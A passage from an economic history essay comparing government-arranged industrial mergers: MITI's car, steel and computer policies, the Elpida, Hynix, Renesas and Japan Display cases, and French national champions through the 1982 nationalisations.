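MITI officials believed that many Japanese industries suffered from "excessive competition", in which too many firms built too much capacity and cut prices until some went bankrupt. Toyota and Nissan's combined share of Japan's passenger car production fell from 83 per cent in 1950 to 59 per cent in 1960, and by 1964 the country had eleven makers. Officials feared that none of them would produce enough cars to match the costs of General Motors or Ford. The economist Martin Bronfenbrenner argued in 1966 that government controls were the main cause of excessive competition, because firms that expect the state to protect their profits will overbuild.

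In 1961 MITI proposed sorting the carmakers into three groups. Two firms, almost certainly Toyota and Nissan, would make ordinary cars. Two or three others would make specialised models such as sports cars, and another two or three would make minicars. No firm could make another group's type of car.

The presidents of the main carmakers sat on a committee that endorsed the general idea in December 1962, but they balked within weeks when MITI turned to specific measures. They agreed that Japan had too many carmakers, but none wanted his own company to leave the industry. Toyota and Nissan stood to gain most, yet they stayed neutral because they disliked giving the government so much control. The smaller makers offered to keep out of cars with engines above 1,000 cc for the time being, but asked for room to develop gas turbines and rotary engines, parallel research that the plan would have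 made harder.

Honda had the most to lose because it had not yet sold a car, and the plan would have shut it out of the market. It was already Japan's largest motorcycle maker and one of the country's largest exporters. It hurried to show a sports car and a small truck at the Tokyo Motor Show in October 1962. When MITI asked about its intentions, Honda sped up again and put its first car on sale a year later without testing it fully. It then had to withdraw and redesign the car. The founder, Soichiro Honda, later said the dispute had delayed his plans by at least a year.

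### The designated-industries bill

MITI knew it was losing its currency controls and tried to replace them with a new law. The Special Measures Law for the Promotion of Designated Industries, which went to the Diet (Japan's parliament) in March 1963, covered cars, tyres, special steel, petrochemicals, ferro-alloys and machinery. It would have let firms in these industries merge, standardise products and coordinate investment, with exemptions from antitrust law where necessary. The government would have provided tax relief, and banks loans.

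The bill had powerful opponents outside the car industry. The Japan Fair Trade Commission, the antitrust authority, thought it would weaken competition law. The banks feared interference with the industrial groups they financed, and Keidanren, the main business federation, did not want officials to have more power over companies. In July the Diet ended its session without acting on the bill, and MITI transferred the officials who had promoted it. The government reintroduced it twice and dropped it in 1964.

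The carmakers' opposition was therefore only part of why the bill failed. Unlike Britain's railways in 1921, Japanese firms had allies who could block it.

### Nissan, Prince and the mergers that fell through

After 1964 MITI had to rely on guidance and on loans from the state-owned Japan Development Bank. The bank's merger loans totaled only 11.9 billion yen (about $33 million), while Mitsubishi alone invested 75 billion yen in its vehicle business between 1966 and 1969. Some firms may also have worried about what MITI would ask in return for a loan.

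The one full merger was between Nissan and Prince, which made well-regarded cars but had a weak sales network and was short of money by late 1964. Prince's main bank tried to arrange a merger with Mazda, which declined. MITI's minister, Yoshio Sakurauchi, then approached Toyota, which also declined, and finally Nissan, which accepted. Prince became part of Nissan on 1 August 1966, and Nissan received a loan of 8 billion yen.

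Toyota's *Motorization and Liberalization of Trade and Capital* quotes Eiji Toyoda, later the company's president, as saying that the Fair Trade Commission approved Nissan's merger with Prince because the merged firm would still be smaller than Toyota. Genther's figures support this: in 1965, Nissan and Prince together had 31.2 per cent of the market and Toyota had 33.9 per cent. MITI found the buyer for Prince, but Prince would probably have needed one anyway.

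Mitsubishi, Isuzu and Fuji Heavy Industries (the maker of Subaru cars) came close to forming the third large group that MITI wanted. Fuji left the talks in May 1968 and allied with Nissan, partly because both firms had the same main bank. In June, Isuzu and Mitsubishi agreed to merge. But both were strong in trucks and weak in cars, so neither could supply what the other lacked. Isuzu also feared that Mitsubishi would absorb it, and the merger collapsed.

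| Maker | Share of car market, 1965 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 33.9% | Remained independent |
| Nissan | 24.4% | Absorbed Prince |
| Mazda | 11.7% | Partnership with Ford |
| Prince | 6.8% | Merged into Nissan, 1966 |
| Mitsubishi | 6.6% | Partnership with Chrysler, announced in 1969 |
| Fuji | 5.4% | Partnership with Nissan, 1968 |
| Isuzu | 4.4% | Partnership with General Motors |
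| Hino | 3.8% | Joined Toyota's group, 1966, and later stopped making cars |
| Daihatsu | 1.6% | Joined Toyota's group, 1967 |
| Honda | 1.3% | Remained independent |
| Suzuki | 0.3% | Remained independent |

The American partnerships were the opposite of what MITI had wanted, and it regarded Mitsubishi's deal with Chrysler as a betrayal. It had worked closely with the carmakers to keep foreign investors out, and one purpose of the mergers was to leave no weak firm for an American company to buy. But in the late 1960s it suggested reducing the industry to two groups, led by Toyota and Nissan. Genther argues that this gave smaller makers another reason to look for American partners, who could help them stay out of either group.

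Japan's car industry grew quickly anyway. American imports of Japanese vehicles rose from 1,806 in 1960 to 422,464 in 1970. Toyota and Nissan also reached the scale that MITI had thought impossible in a crowded market. Their combined share stopped falling in the mid-1960s and settled at about 60 per cent of a much larger total.

### Yawata and Fuji become Nippon Steel

The Press' *Japanese Plan Steel Merger* (1968) reported that Yawata and Fuji Steel (unrelated to the carmaker) had been a single company until the American occupation authorities broke it up in 1950. According to The Shashi's *Nippon Steel*, the heads of the two firms agreed in 1966 to reunite them and then told the trade minister. The state's role was therefore closer to permitting the merger than to brokering it. MITI may have unintentionally supplied part of the motive. Under the system for coordinating investment, Yawata,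 with 100,000 employees, could build one extra furnace, the same as a far smaller rival. Yawata's head concluded that his company should grow too big for such rules to restrain it.

The Fair Trade Commission was the main obstacle to the merger. Ninety economists also published a joint objection. The two firms made 34 per cent of Japan's steel and together would have completely dominated the market for a few products. Time's *Japan* reported that the Commission made them reduce their market share in heavy rails, tinplate and foundry iron. They also had to transfer 1.5 per cent of their production facilities to Kobe Steel and 0.3 per cent to another rival, Nihon Kokan. The merged company, Nippon Steel, was formed in 1970 as the world's second-largest steelmaker.

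The average price of steel was about 50 per cent higher in the 1970s than in the 1960s, but two oil crises account for at least part of the rise. To isolate the effect of the merger, Myojo and Ohashi (2010), in *Assessing the Consequences of a Horizontal Merger and its Remedies*, built a model of the large steelmakers with data from 1960 to 1979. They then simulated the 1970s with Yawata and Fuji still separate. They had no direct figures for marginal cost, the cost of making one more ton, so they worked it out from prices and market shares:

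marginal cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ elasticity of demand)

Suppose steel sells for 100 and the elasticity is 3, close to their estimates. Two firms that each hold 20 per cent of the market would then each have a marginal cost of about 93. If they merge and keep 36 per cent of the market, the formula gives a marginal cost of 88. The reasoning is that a merged firm with unchanged costs would have cut its output to raise the price, so one that keeps most of its sales must have lowered its costs.

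On this basis, Myojo and Ohashi estimate that the merger lowered Nippon Steel's marginal cost by 4.1 per cent and raised steel prices by only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Dissatisfied customers could buy instead from small mills that melted scrap in electric furnaces. In Williamson's trade-off, a price rise this small does almost no harm, so the cost saving easily outweighs it.

The merger also changed how the steelmakers invested. In the 1960s they had expanded in response to one another. After the merger, Nippon Steel restrained its investment and its rivals invested more, although Myojo and Ohashi accept that slowing demand may explain part of the change. They also find that transferring equipment to Kobe and Nihon Kokan did more harm than good, costing the economy 21 billion yen a year, because Nippon Steel would have used it more efficiently.

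This is some of the best evidence that a merger of direct competitors can cut costs, but it depends on each steelmaker having chosen its output independently. If Nippon Steel kept its market share for some other reason, such as an understanding with its rivals, the formula would show a saving that did not exist. The Shashi's *Integrating the two-headed giant after the Yawata–Fuji merger (1970)* also gives some reason for doubt. It compares the two companies' cultures to water and oil, and says that the leadership avoided a quick reorganisation. Nippon Steel was still the world's second-largest steelmaker forty years after the merger, and in 2011 it won approval to merge with Sumitomo Metals.

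### Computers: three pairs instead of one company

Foreign machines made up 79 per cent of the value of computers delivered in Japan in 1961. MITI's control over foreign companies helped Japanese makers get started. *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) describes a 1960 deal in which MITI allowed IBM to send its Japanese profits home. In return, IBM licensed its basic patents to Japanese firms and postponed making computers in Japan for two years.

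MITI also proposed that one state-backed company should make all of Japan's computers, partly to win over the Ministry of Finance, which did not want to subsidise several firms. The computer makers refused to give up control of manufacturing and sales, and the plan failed.

Instead, MITI combined only some of the makers' activities. Three of them shared a research project, with up to 350 million yen in subsidies. Seven set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC), which bought their machines and rented them to customers, because few Japanese makers could afford to wait years for rental income as IBM did. When a customer returned a computer, its maker had to buy it back from JECC at its remaining book value, so a firm with a poor machine had to give back some of the money it had received early.

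The computer makers had resisted a single company, but the aircraft makers went along with one that carried their risks. In 1959 the government and six manufacturers founded a company to build an airliner, the YS-11. The company paid the manufacturers their costs plus a profit, so they had little reason to save money or ask what airlines wanted. It lost 14.5 billion yen in the 1970 financial year alone.

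In 1970 MITI asked for money to help the industry compete with IBM's new System/370. The Ministry of Finance again objected to funding so many firms, and MITI offered to put the six remaining makers into three pairs. It notified them in April 1971, and by November they had paired up:

- Fujitsu and Hitachi, which produced the M Series;
- NEC and Toshiba, which produced the ACOS series;
- Mitsubishi Electric and Oki Electric, which produced the COSMO series.

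The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Three Groups of Japanese Manufacturers* puts the total subsidy for all three groups at about 57 billion yen for 1972 to 1976. Shimamoto says each group received this amount, but the museum's figure fits the budget better. The government planned to spend 34.1 billion yen over the first three years, and the same yearly rate over five years comes to about 57 billion.

The pairs cooperated on research and developed new product lines, but the six firms never merged, and Fujitsu and Hitachi continued to make large computers separately. In the late 1980s Tech Monitor ranked Hitachi third and NEC fourth among suppliers of large computers in Japan. Fujitsu became the world's second-largest maker after IBM, according to *Fujitsu Limited*, and left the business around 2000.

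Japanese computers had outsold foreign ones in Japan since 1968, so the industry was already competitive before the pairings. But the new models were ready when Japan fully opened its computer market in April 1976, and the surge in imports that some had feared did not come. That year MITI also backed a joint chip project.

### Did MITI's guidance work?

Johnson argues that the speed and form of Japan's growth cannot be explained without MITI. His opponents include the economist Hugh Patrick, who thought growth came mainly from private firms responding to fairly free markets. Johnson points out that Patrick's own approach left over 40 per cent of the growth in output unexplained, and thinks industrial policy can account for some of it. But better management or imported know-how might also explain it, so the unexplained part is not evidence for MITI in particular. Johnson's case is stronger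 when he cites specific powers, such as the control of technology imports. He acknowledges that companies sometimes revolted, but says this was rare.

Anchordoguy, in *Computers, Inc*, also credits the government, but for protection, cheap finance, joint research and the rental company rather than for consolidation. In her account, these helped Japanese computer makers catch up, while keen competition between them kept the technology from stagnating. Okazaki similarly thinks Japanese policy in general helped because other groups restrained MITI when it tried to intervene too much.

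Other scholars doubt that Japanese politicians ever gave officials the means to direct investment. Beason and Weinstein's *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (1993, final version 1996) tested what policy achieved across the economy by comparing how much help each industry received through cheap loans, subsidies, tax relief and trade protection. If MITI had been picking winners, most of the help should have gone to industries that grew quickly or had increasing returns to scale, where doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

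Beason and Weinstein found that a disproportionate share of Japan's industrial support went to slow-growing industries and to those with decreasing returns. They also tested whether support raised total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used) and found no evidence that it did.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Japan grew because officials moved money into the industries of the future. It is weaker evidence about mergers, because figures for whole industries cannot show whether Nissan gained from buying Prince. Statistics on loans and tariffs also leave out informal guidance. Selection is a problem too, since a government that helps declining industries will seem to get poor results even if the help slows the decline.

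MITI could also have been right about protection but wrong about mergers. Carmakers and officials worked together to delay foreign competition, which may well have helped the industry through its early years. But they disagreed about how many Japanese firms there should be, and on that question the companies judged their own strength better than MITI did.

In petrochemicals, MITI had the power to limit the number of firms, but its policy still backfired. In 1967 it began to approve new ethylene plants only if they could make 300,000 tons a year, expecting this to keep small firms out. But optimistic forecasts encouraged many companies to build plants of that size, and the industry had far too much capacity in the 1970s.

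### What Honda's refusal can show

A failed merger plan shows how the firms perform separately, which nobody can observe after a completed merger. MITI's plan would have kept Honda out of car making on the grounds that Japan had enough carmakers, but Honda became one of the most successful. This is direct evidence that officials could not tell which firms to keep, even with the industry's presidents on their committee. But it doesn't show how well a merged industry would have performed. Perhaps Toyota and Nissan would have grown faster with fewer rivals, and the wide range of models available to Japanese buyers may have cost more to build than a smaller range would have.

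The firms that refused to merge differed from the one that agreed. Honda could refuse because it earned money from motorcycles, while Prince agreed because it was running out of cash. Selection bias would distort any comparison between Honda and Prince's factories under Nissan. MITI's plan may also have affected Honda by making it enter the car market sooner.

Conditions in the 1960s were unusually favourable for small carmakers. Sales at home were growing fast, and the government restricted imports until 1965 and charged tariffs of 35 to 40 per cent on cars until 1968. Eleven firms might not have survived in a stagnant market such as the one British aircraft makers faced. American partners also helped some of the smaller Japanese carmakers.

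Some of the consolidation MITI wanted came later through the companies' own deals. By 2020 Toyota owned Daihatsu and had stakes in Suzuki, Mazda and Subaru, and Nissan effectively controlled Mitsubishi, according to CarExpert's *Japanese government wanted Honda Nissan merger*. Honda was still independent. Motor1's *Japanese Government Wanted Nissan-Honda Merger* (2020) says government advisers had reportedly suggested in late 2019 that Honda merge with Nissan, but both firms rejected the idea before it reached their boards. The two companies agreed to explore a merger in December 2024, but Automotive World's *As merger becomes acquisition Honda and Nissan scrap talks* reports that they later ended the talks.

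## Merged chip and display makers compared: Elpida, Renesas, Japan Display and Hynix

In the 1960s Japan's carmakers could reject MITI's merger plans because their sales were growing. By the late 1990s the country's electronics groups were losing money on memory chips, and merging let them share the cost of staying in the business. Between 1999 and 2012 such mergers produced Elpida in memory chips, Renesas in chips for cars and machinery, and Japan Display in screens. Two South Korean memory-chip makers merged to form Hynix in 1999, the same year as Elpida.

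Elpida went bankrupt. Hynix nearly did, but now earns enormous profits from the AI boom. Renesas recovered after a state-backed fund rescued it, while Japan Display, backed by the same fund, kept losing money.

### Elpida

Elpida made DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. One maker's DRAM chips can usually replace another's, so makers get similar prices. Those prices swing widely because a factory takes years to build and costs almost as much to leave idle as to run.

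NEC and Hitachi pooled their DRAM businesses in December 1999. MITI strongly backed the merger, according to *Collapse of Elpida Tarnishes Hopes for Industrial Policy Revival*. But the two companies were probably already prepared to merge, since Korean and Taiwanese competition had pushed prices down and other Japanese firms were leaving the business.

Elpida did badly under its parents, NEC and Hitachi. *Elpida Memory*, a company history, puts its market share at only about 4 per cent in 2002, when both parents refused to invest more. That November Yukio Sakamoto, an outsider, became president and made the company less dependent on them. Elpida took over Mitsubishi Electric's DRAM business in 2003 and listed its shares in 2004.

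Elpida expanded heavily in 2006 and 2007, shortly before memory prices collapsed, and in 2009 it reported a loss of nearly ¥180 billion. MITI's successor, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), had created a scheme that let the state-owned Development Bank of Japan buy shares in a struggling company if private investors also took part. The government would cover 80 per cent of any loss. Elpida was the first company to use the scheme and received ¥30 billion, so the government stood to lose up to ¥24 billion on the shares.

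*Taking ¥30bn of state preferred shares under the Industrial Revitalisation Act (2009)* argues that the ¥30bn was enough to postpone the crisis but too little to tie a large bank to Elpida's survival. The rescue plan also relied on an alliance with Taiwanese chipmakers that never happened. Prosecutors later charged a senior METI official who had worked on the rescue with insider trading in Elpida's shares.

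Elpida had to repay or refinance ¥92 billion of bonds and loans by April 2012. *Elpida files for bankruptcy protection after bailout fails* reports that the company could not reach a deal with METI, the Development Bank and its main lenders. It filed for bankruptcy on 27 February with debts of ¥448 billion ($5.5 billion), the largest bankruptcy of a Japanese manufacturer up to then, according to Associated Press (2012). The American memory maker Micron completed its purchase of Elpida in July 2013.

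### Hynix and the "Big Deal"

South Korea's government pushed much harder. After the 1997 financial crisis, President Kim Dae-jung wanted the country's indebted conglomerates to swap businesses so that each would focus on fewer industries. Under this "Big Deal" programme, LG and Hyundai were to combine their chip businesses. Computable's *LG Semicon spartelt tegen in fusieproces* (1998) reported that the merged firm would have 17 per cent of the market, just behind Samsung's 19 per cent.

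Hyundai and LG both wanted the controlling 70 per cent stake in the merged chip maker, and in late 1998 they were still arguing over which foreign consultant should choose between them, Tech Monitor reported. On 24 December the consultancy Arthur D. Little recommended Hyundai, but LG rejected the advice. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, proposed merging in steps over about three years, starting with a joint research company. This approach might have shown whether the two could work together before either gave up its factories.

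The government instead put pressure on LG through credit. The journalist Mike Newlands reported that government-controlled banks refused LG new loans and threatened to call in existing ones. LG Semicon, the group's chip company, had debts estimated at $3.9 billion, so without the banks it had poor alternatives to a deal. LG gave in in early January 1999. No statute forced it to sell, but the merger was close to compelled. Korean sources also told Newlands that the government had promised LG favours in return, which is hard to confirm.

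LG still received 2.56 trillion won, then about $2.2 billion, according to SK hynix's *Hyundai Receives 91.22 Million LG Semicon Shares on July 7*, which adds that American and European authorities had cleared the merger. Tech Monitor reported that Hyundai expected to save as much as $6 billion over five years. But LG Semicon's workers had threatened to strike, and Hyundai also faced a brain drain there, according to Newlands.

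Memory prices collapsed in 2001, and the merged company, by then called Hynix, could not pay its debts. Its creditors, several of them state-owned banks, extended some loans and exchanged others for shares. In April 2002 Hynix's board rejected a sale of its memory business to Micron, which the creditors had supported. The following year the US Commerce Department concluded that the Korean government had directed the bailout, and the United States put a duty of about 44 per cent on Hynix's DRAM. South Korea replied that the banks had made commercial decisions.

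The creditors kept Hynix going until SK Telecom, part of the SK group, bought about a fifth of the shares in February 2012 and took control. Elpida filed for bankruptcy the same month.

Hynix, now SK hynix, is a major supplier of high-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM chips beside an AI processor so that data reaches it quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Long-term agreements with 14 cloud companies cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and it expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that contracts are replacing the industry's cycle of boom and bust, at least for now.

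### Renesas and Japan Display

The Innovation Network Corporation of Japan (INCJ), a fund that the government set up with private companies in 2009, was the main owner of both Renesas and Japan Display. Most of its investments were in young companies, but 12 industrial restructurings accounted for ¥797 billion of the ¥1,360 billion it had approved by March 2024, according to METI's review of the fund's performance, *令和5年度株式会社INCJの業務の実績評価について*.

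Renesas combined the chip businesses of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric in 2003 and added NEC's in 2010. It specialises in microcontrollers, small processors that control, for example, a car's engine or brakes. By 2012 it needed rescuing, and INCJ and a group of customers agreed to invest ¥150 billion. The fund took 69 per cent of the shares in 2013. *Accepting a ¥150 billion rescue from INCJ and its own customers (2012)* explains that the government and the customers both worried about a foreign fund taking control of a firm that supplied Japan's carmakers. It also suggests that Renesas might have recovered faster with foreign money.

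INCJ sold the last of its Renesas stake, less than 7 per cent of the company, in November 2023 for ¥279 billion, nearly twice the cost of the whole rescue. METI does not say separately how much the fund recovered from Renesas, but by March 2024 the fund had recovered ¥2,044 billion from the ¥804 billion it had invested in restructurings and overseas deals. Arab News (2025) attributes much of the fund's overall gain to Renesas.

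Renesas lost money in the first half of 2025 but returned to profit in the first half of 2026 (*Renesas Electronics Swings To H1 Profit On Higher Revenue, Lower Finance Costs*, 2026). It expects full-year 2026 revenue of ¥1,667 billion and an operating margin of 33.2 per cent (Chiang, *Renesas expands AI data center capacity, targets 33.2% margin in 2026*, 2026).

The fund was involved in Japan Display from the start. In November 2011 it agreed with Sony, Toshiba and Hitachi to combine the three companies' businesses making small and medium-sized screens, and it invested ¥200 billion the next year. Japan Display went public in March 2014. The offering went badly, but The Japan Times' *Japan Display earns big return for INCJ despite IPO flop* (2014) valued the fund's investment at ¥319.6 billion and noted that the company had become profitable.

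Japan Display then lost money in each of the nine years to March 2026, about ¥667 billion in all, according to its annual securities reports, *有価証券報告書* (2022) and *有価証券報告書* (2026). The loss for the year to March 2018 alone was ¥239.7 billion, according to the 2022 report. Annual sales fell from ¥719 billion to ¥132 billion over the nine years.

INCJ kept putting in money and eventually supplied ¥462 billion in investment and loans, more than twice its original stake. By the time it sold its last shares in March 2025, it had recovered ¥307.3 billion and lost ¥154.7 billion (*150 B. Yen Left Irrecoverable after Japan Fund's Aid for JDI*). This looks like a soft budget constraint. The fund's chairman, Toshiyuki Shiga, rejects the criticism that it bailed out failing companies. In *これまでの活動の総括*, a summary of the fund's work, Shiga (2025) maintains that it chose the best option at each stage and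 that its additional investments made economic sense.

Japan Display lost ¥7.0 billion in the half-year to September 2026, down from ¥11.4 billion a year earlier (*JDI Reports Smaller Net Loss for April-Sept*, 2026). Its assets again exceed its debts, which removes one threat to its stock exchange listing. Part of the improvement in its balance sheet came from its controlling shareholder, Ichigo Trust, which paid about ¥9.6 billion for new shares in May.

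| Company | What the state did | Public money | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elpida | Encouraged the merger, then bought shares in a crisis | ¥30 billion in shares; taxpayers bore part of the loss | Part of Micron since 2013 |
| Hynix | Forced the merger by restricting LG's credit; state-owned banks later joined its rescue | Loans and debt exchanged for shares, with the state's part in dispute | 80% operating margin in the third quarter |
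| Renesas | Led a rescue after the mergers | Most of ¥150 billion, recovered several times over | Expects a 33.2% operating margin |
| Japan Display | Helped arrange the merger and became the main owner | ¥462 billion, of which ¥307.3 billion came back | Still losing money |

### What might explain the different results

Shared ownership may have delayed decisions at Elpida and Renesas, but ending it did not guarantee success. Elpida's failure is often blamed on joint control by its parent companies, and this fits the early years. NEC and Hitachi owned a business that neither wanted to finance, and it improved once an outsider ran it. But Elpida had been independent of them for years when it went bankrupt in 2012. Hynix belonged to one group after its merger and still almost failed within three years. At Japan Display, a single fund had the largest say from the beginning.

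Exchange rates do more to explain why Elpida and Hynix fared differently. DRAM sells in dollars, and a dollar was worth about ¥120 in mid-2007 but only about ¥80 in early 2012. A chip priced at $2 on both dates would have brought Elpida ¥240 in 2007 and ¥160 in 2012. Over the same period the won weakened from about 930 per dollar to 1,130, so Hynix's receipts for the same chip would have risen from 1,860 won to 2,260. The difference in profit was smaller than the difference in receipts, because both firms also bought equipment and materials priced in dollars.

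Elpida blamed its bankruptcy on the strong yen, intense competition, and floods in Thailand that disrupted hard-drive production and reduced demand for memory, according to Associated Press' *Japanese chipmaker Elpida files for bankruptcy* (2012). The company had an obvious reason to blame events outside its control, but the yen did weaken sharply within a year of the filing. The exchange rate cannot explain why Renesas and Japan Display fared differently, since both benefited from the weaker yen.

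The capacity Elpida added during the boom was ready only in the slump. Hynix also lost heavily in 2008, so poor timing alone doesn't explain their different outcomes. Hynix's creditors supported it through its worst years, whereas Elpida's lenders would not refinance it in 2012. But *Taking ¥30bn* doubts that more money would have saved Elpida, because by 2009 every DRAM maker except Samsung depended on its government or its banks. More aid might only have delayed Elpida's failure.

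Japan Display erred more in its choice of technology than in its timing. It opened a large new liquid-crystal line at its Mobara factory in June 2013, and phone makers then moved to OLED screens, whose pixels produce their own light. By the late 2010s Apple accounted for more than half of Japan Display's sales, so Apple's switch to OLED hurt it especially badly.

Renesas also relied on one industry, but its customers depended on it too. A carmaker that designs a Renesas microcontroller into an engine cannot quickly replace it with another firm's, which is why customers helped pay for the rescue. Apple, by contrast, could buy screens from several suppliers. The number of customers may therefore matter less than how easily they can switch suppliers.

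Japan Display was also slow to close plants. It sold one factory in 2018 and another in 2020, then ended production at three more between March 2023 and November 2025, leaving a single factory in Japan. In the first half-year after the Mobara plant closed, sales fell by a third but the loss narrowed, which suggests that the plant had been costing more than it earned. At Renesas, INCJ credited the "methodical implementation of structural reforms" in a statement that Renesas (2023) published. INCJ was praising its own investment, but Renesas did become profitable, while Japan Display did not.

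Closing Mobara earlier would have reduced the losses, but it would not have given Japan Display an OLED screen to sell. The company may also have kept plants open because it hoped Apple's orders would return, in which case its dependence on Apple helped delay the closures.

### Why four cases cannot isolate a cause

If each of the five explanations (parent control, exchange rates, investment timing, dependence on one customer and slow closures) were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations. Four companies can show at most four of them, so many different accounts would fit all four results equally well.

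Comparing the companies in pairs helps only a little, because each pair differed in several ways. Elpida and Hynix made the same product through the same slumps, but they differed in currency, how hard the state had pushed and how patient their lenders were. South Korea also had Samsung, so its merger left the country with two large DRAM makers, while Japan ended up with one. INCJ was the main owner of both Renesas and Japan Display, but the two companies sold different products to different customers. The fund also invested in Renesas after its mergers and in Japan Display at its creation, so their results don't show whether it was better at rescuing companies than at creating them.

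INCJ's large profit on Renesas is weak evidence that the mergers that formed the company created value. The fund bought its shares when Renesas was in serious trouble, and a low purchase price can produce a high return even if the earlier mergers destroyed value. Profits were also not typical of the fund. According to METI's review, 42 of the 113 investments it had exited by March 2024 made money, and the other 71 lost money or broke even.

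How successful these mergers look also depends on when they are judged. In 2014 Japan Display seemed to show that a government could combine struggling businesses and make a profit, but by 2025 the fund had lost a third of its money. In 2002 Hynix's Big Deal merger looked like an expensive failure, since the government had forced two indebted chip makers together and state-owned banks were helping to keep the merged company in business. In 2026 it looks like one of the most profitable industrial mergers ever arranged.

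Discounted to 1999 at 10 per cent a year, SK hynix's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 alone would be worth about 6.4 trillion won, two and a half times what Hyundai paid for LG Semicon. This comparison excludes the creditors' losses and everything that Hynix's owners later spent on factories and research. The profit also can't all be credited to the merger, because it depended on a boom that nobody in 1999 was planning for and on later decisions to develop memory for AI.

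The merger should be compared with what Hyundai and LG would have achieved separately. Both might have failed in 2001, which would make the merger a great success. Or one of them might have survived with less debt and profited from the same shortage, as Samsung has done without a merger. The 2026 profits can't settle this, because they show only that Hynix survived long enough to benefit.

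## French national champions and the making of Airbus

Japan Display had lost a main customer, a risk French governments often spared their champions by being that customer themselves. From the 1960s to the 1980s they merged rival firms in computers, electrical equipment, aircraft and steel, and the mergers mostly worked best where a public body bought the product. Airbus grew out of the same policy, but it had to sell to airlines worldwide.

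### One or two firms per industry

French planners in the 1960s thought that most domestic firms were too small to face American competitors or the open borders of the new Common Market. The Fifth Plan, the government's economic plan for 1966 to 1970, called for a few groups of international size, often just one or two in each major industry. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, says the aim was for champions to lead certain sectors, compete abroad and benefit from returns to scale.

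The economist Élie Cohen notes in *Industrial Policies in France* (2007) that the state used much the same subsidies, cheap loans and sector plans everywhere, with radically different effects. Sometimes it was trying to steer strong firms, and sometimes propping up weak ones whose collapse would have caused a political row. Where France lacked an industry it considered vital to its independence, it launched what Cohen calls a "grand project".

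In a successful grand project, a public agency paid for research and early production, the government kept foreign suppliers out, and a public body bought the result. The state railway SNCF bought Alstom's high-speed trains, for example, and the electricity company EDF bought nuclear reactors. The champion then drew on this experience to export. The state sometimes abandoned French technology when its users objected, as it did with the gas-graphite reactor, the Diamant rocket and the Aérotrain, a hovering train. Cohen's *Dirigisme, industrial policy and industrialist rhetoric* treats the grand projects as an exception within French industrial policy, since the state ignored its ordinary rules to carry them out.

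### Computers, electrical equipment, steel and aircraft

In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Bull, France's main computer maker. The US government then held up the export of a large American computer that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. The French government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul. The plan merged smaller French computer businesses, owned by electrical and engineering groups, into a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII).

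Cohen writes that CII was meant to build a powerful scientific computer "free from any American technological input". But one of its first machines, the 10070, was a version of an American design. A new agency financed CII's products and made government departments buy them, but most computers went to private businesses, which could choose IBM, and the government would not shut IBM out. CII's private owners also wanted to sell commercial machines instead of the scientific ones the state had in mind. In 1975 the government agreed to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, which was partly American, and pulled out of a European computer alliance with Siemens and Philips.

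Cohen blames both the lack of a large public market and the owners' different plans. These causes are hard to separate, because the owners had good reason to make commercial machines if the state was going to buy so few of the other kind.

In electrical equipment, the two largest groups divided the market while remaining independent. Under a 1969 agreement nicknamed the "Yalta of electronics", the Compagnie Générale d'Électricité (CGE) took power equipment and telephone exchanges, and Thomson took most of the rest of electronics. The agreement lasted only until 1976, when Thomson went back into telephone exchanges by taking over the French businesses of two foreign makers. The government encouraged this because it was about to spend heavily on the telephone network and wanted more French suppliers.

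Steel had no comparable public customer. In 1966 the government offered the steelmakers cheap loans in return for mergers and new investment, and within a few years two groups, later called Usinor and Sacilor, made most of the country's steel. Both borrowed heavily to expand, and then demand collapsed after 1974. In 1978 the state and the banks exchanged much of the groups' debt for shares, which gave the state effective control. The groups became profitable again only in the late 1980s, under joint management and with less than half the workforce of 1974. The original mergers had left the old steelworks of Lorraine open, and later governments closed them.

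The aircraft merger was simpler because the state already owned the firms. On 1 January 1970 it combined Sud-Aviation, Nord-Aviation and the missile company SEREB into one company, soon known as Aérospatiale. The new company made airliners, helicopters and missiles, while the privately owned Dassault continued to build France's fighters. France therefore had two large aircraft makers, as Britain did at the time, but the French firms overlapped much less.

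### The nationalisations of 1982

The Socialist government elected in 1981 wanted to own the champions as well as finance them. A law of 11 February 1982 nationalised five industrial groups:

- CGE;
- Thomson-Brandt, the parent of the Thomson businesses;
- Saint-Gobain, which made glass and had moved into computers;
- Pechiney-Ugine-Kuhlmann, which made aluminium, special steel and chemicals;
- Rhône-Poulenc, which made chemicals and medicines.

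The law also covered 39 banks and the financial companies Paribas and Suez. Separately, the government completed its takeover of Usinor and Sacilor, and negotiated majority control of the missile maker Matra, Dassault and CII's successor.

The Constitutional Council had rejected an earlier version of the law, mainly because the compensation for shareholders was too low. The state ultimately paid them roughly 40 billion francs in bonds, which it redeemed over 15 years. It then had to put tens of billions more into the companies, particularly the steelmakers.

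Moving businesses between groups became much easier because the state now owned both the buyer and the seller, whereas private owners would have argued over the price of each factory. In 1983 the state broke up Pechiney's chemical business and gave most of it to the state oil company Elf and to Rhône-Poulenc. It transferred Pechiney's special steel business to Sacilor and made Saint-Gobain leave the computer industry.

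The largest swap of businesses took Thomson back out of the telephone business. In 1983, the heads of Thomson and CGE agreed that CGE would take Thomson's telephone-exchange business and Thomson would take CGE's consumer and military electronics. The state telephone administration objected because its two main French suppliers would no longer compete, but the government approved the swap.

A conservative government began to sell the groups after four years. A 1986 law listed 65 companies for privatisation, and Saint-Gobain, Paribas, CGE and Suez were among the first to go. The stock market crash of October 1987 interrupted the programme, and most of the remaining industrial groups returned to private owners between 1993 and 1999. The first sales raised around 70 billion francs, well above the compensation paid in 1982. This isn't evidence that public ownership made the groups more valuable,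 because the sales included companies that the state had owned since 1945, and share prices in Paris had risen severalfold since 1982.

### Public customers and private ones

| Industry | Main customer in France | What happened |
|---|---|---|
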